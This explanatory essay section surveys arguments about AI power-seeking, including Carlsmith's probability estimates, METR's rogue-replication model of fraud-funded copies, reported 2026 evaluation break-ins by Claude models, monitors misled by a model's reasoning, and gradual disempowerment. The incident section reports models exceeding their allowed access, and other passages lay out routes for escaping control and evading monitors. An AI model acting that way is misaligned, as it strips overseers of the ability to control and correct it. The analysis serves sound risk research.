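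Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of two options gives it more power. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to bring about the few good ones. Almost any agent would find nearly absolute power tempting, since it could then get whatever outcome it wanted. But if AI systems operate in a world like today's, where nobody can realistically hope for such power and seeking it is risky, the usefulness of power is a poor guide to their behaviour.

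This makes a slow build-up of power harder to explain. The motive is strongest when a system could gain an enormous amount, and weakest when it could gain only a little and might get caught. A system would have reason to take small, risky steps mainly if it expected them to lead to much larger gains, so premise 2 depends partly on premise 3.

### From seeking power to keeping it

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats the move from seeking power to holding it as a separate step. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming that the previous ones are true:

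| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems will be much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% |
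| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Compounding matters most for the fifth claim. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, would be terrible but very far from control. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially at large scale. Someone who accepted all his other numbers but gave this step a 10 per cent chance would get an overall probability of about 1.3 per cent.

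Carlsmith expects early attempts by AI systems to gain control to provoke a response. If an AI system stole money or seized infrastructure, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on bans. Nuclear accidents similarly curbed the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He thinks this negative feedback might well be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

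Efforts to correct a misaligned AI could fail. Training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. Careful developers may fall behind careless ones. More capable systems may also be better at judging what they can get away with, so incidents could become rarer while the danger grows.

But a system that behaves well to avoid detection gives up gains that might have made later ones easier. It would then have to either build its position in ways people accept, such as earning money or doing useful work, or risk everything on one large attempt. As with salami tactics, the steps that do most to make later ones easier are also the most likely to cause alarm.

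An AI system might also do better by cooperating. One commenter on Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, argues that a system could get very rich through trade and law, so a takeover might not be worthwhile even if it were easy. Another expects an AI with very different values to find nearly everything people could offer it worthless. Carlsmith agrees that returns matter, noting that few people find it worthwhile to try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also concedes that instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of his original report.

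### Money, computers and copies

An AI's gains would compound most directly if it earned or stole money, used it to rent computers, and ran more copies of itself to bring in more money. In an analysis published in November 2024, METR called this scenario rogue replication and found no decisive barrier to a rogue population growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. METR thought the copies could raise money through online fraud and spread across many small, hidden groups of computers, which would make them hard to shut down.

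Whether such a population would grow depends on a few quantities. Suppose each copy brings in e dollars a month and costs h dollars a month to run. Starting a new copy costs K dollars, and people find and shut down a fraction d of the copies each month. If the copies spend everything they have left on making more copies, the population grows when

e > h + d × K

In other words, a copy has to pay for its own computer and for its share of replacing the copies that people shut down. If running a copy costs $1,000 a month, starting one costs $2,000 and people shut down 20 per cent a month, the break-even point is $1,400. A population that starts with 100 copies then develops as follows:

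| Monthly income per copy | Monthly growth | Copies after 1 year | Copies after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,300 | −5% | 54 | 29 |
| $1,400 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| $1,500 | 5% | 180 | 323 |
| $2,000 | 30% | 2,330 | about 54,000 |

Small differences in income matter a great deal near the break-even point. But income per copy would probably fall as the population grew, because the copies would compete for the same work or victims. Suppose the first copy brings in $2,000 a month, and each additional copy reduces every copy's income by 10 cents. If people shut down 20 per cent of copies each month, growth stops at 6,000 copies. At 40 per cent, it stops at 2,000, and at 50 per cent the population can't grow at all.

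A rogue population can also grow while its share of the world's computing power shrinks. Growth of 5 per cent a month is about 80 per cent a year, which would be too slow to keep up if computing power doubled every year. Legitimate AI businesses rent the same computers, and they don't have to hide or keep replacing copies, so they can grow as fast on a lower income. A rogue AI that steals doesn't pay for what it takes, but large thefts give people more reason to look for it.

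The condition would be different inside an AI company, where a rogue system wouldn't have to pay for its computers and would only have to start copies faster than the staff found them. METR studied this possibility in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, one possible motive comes from training that rewards agents for convincing people they have solved a problem, by any means they can find.

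### Which limits apply to software?

Software would avoid some of the problems that stop empires from growing. A copy works as well as the original on the same kind of computer anywhere, so an AI system would lose very little strength with distance. It wouldn't have to recruit officials or win over a conquered population. A captured computer might be nearly as useful to it as one it already had, unlike most conquered provinces. Carlsmith adds that copies of a system might coordinate much better than groups of people do.

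Depending on other people's hardware is a much bigger problem for software than for a state. A cloud company can cut off an AI system by closing an account. Identical copies are also likely to share weaknesses, so a method that finds one copy may find most of the others. And a system couldn't easily build its own hardware, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars and would be hard to hide.

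Rented or stolen computing power is therefore a weak basis for control as long as people can take it back. That could change if AI systems ran the chip factories, power stations and repair robots. Removing a system might also do more damage than people could bear. Carlsmith imagines one with so many backup copies that destroying them all would require something as drastic as shutting down the internet.

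### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several AI systems gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, which is some evidence about whether one gain leads to another. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving Claude models and mentions OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet.

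In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers its original three incidents and a fourth it had found since. In each case, a model was looking for a hidden piece of information in a security exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 made a short chain of gains. It got harmful software onto 15 outside systems and used information from one of them to get into a security company's database. It also tried to get money for something it needed, failed, and found a free substitute. The case shows that access can lead to more access, but not how often, because the model was trying to complete one task and had no reason to break into as many systems as it could.

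The incidents don't look like attempts to build up power. Each model worked alone, in runs of 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5, for example, kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Another model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

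A system can evidently gain access and try to get money just to finish a task, without any long-term plan. This supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, but it also suggests that the system may stop seeking access and money once the task ends. None of the incidents tested whether a model could keep its gains once people tried to remove it.

The incidents did test how quickly people notice a break-in. One of the four happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, even though the model hadn't tried to hide anything. The company now monitors its models more closely and has added tests for this kind of behaviour. In one test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. The models in the incidents lacked the security safeguards that Anthropic puts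 on its released products, so similar behaviour should be less likely in ordinary use.

### Would AI systems check one another?

If many AI systems had different goals, they might get in each other's way, as rival states do. Carlsmith thinks they could compete or cooperate, but that humans could lose out either way. Rivalry between strong actors doesn't necessarily protect a weak one. Chimpanzees have no say in how people run the world, even though no single person rules it, and Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves despite being rivals.

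AI systems would be better at checking each other if they had different weaknesses. Suppose ten systems monitor another one, and each has a 50% chance of noticing its misbehavior. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If they are copies with the same blind spots, the chance is one in two. Copies are also more likely to share goals, which would make it easier for them to act together.

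One system's reasoning can also mislead another. Anthropic found that some of its newer automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated. The same monitors would have caught the other incidents, and a separate set that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Losing influence without an opponent

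People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government.

They argue that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both a reason to treat people reasonably well. If AI can do the work and fight the wars, that reason gets weaker. Each decision to rely on AI can make sense by itself, since a company that keeps slower human staff may lose business to one that doesn't. People's losses in one area can then lead to losses in another, for example if highly automated companies lobby against laws that protect human jobs.

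In this scenario, people's loss of influence compounds because they need influence to defend what they have left. No AI system has to accumulate anything for this to happen, and there is no leader for people to unite against.

Suppose companies and officials hand over another 4 percentage points of all important decisions to AI each year, and people win back one point a year for every 20 they still hold. The two effects balance when people make 80 per cent of the decisions. If people start with 90 per cent, their share grows, but if they start with 70 per cent, they lose half a point in the first year and about 6 points in the first ten. Their share reaches zero after about 43 years, with 31 points lost in the last ten.

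Better AI would raise the tipping point. If companies and officials handed over 4.75 points a year, people would need 95 per cent of the decisions to avoid losing influence, so those who start with 90 per cent would now lose it too. People might therefore start to lose influence because automation had become more attractive, even if they made no new mistakes.

One could object that people don't need to work to have influence. If they own shares in AI systems and can vote, they might end up both rich and in charge. How well this works depends on whether ownership is widespread and whether governments keep listening to voters whose work they no longer need.

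Oil-rich countries provide a rough test, because their governments depend less on taxing people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after studying countries over a longer period. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may survive a government no longer needing its people's work if they already exist when that happens. But very capable AI might let a government do without the human officials, police and soldiers that oil-rich governments still need.

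Another objection is that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this point in criticising the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. This is a significant weakness, because if many people lost their jobs, the resulting drop in spending or political backlash could slow investment in AI, and their loss of influence might level off long before they lost control. Competition between countries would work against such a slowdown, because a government that slowed AI down might fear falling behind.

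*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI takes over so many jobs that people can no longer afford basic necessities. It discusses remedies that include managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Regular payments to everyone would prevent the poverty, just as a wealth tax in the yard-sale model prevents one person from taking everything. The payments would do less to preserve people's influence, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work could later reduce them unless citizens had another way to stop it.
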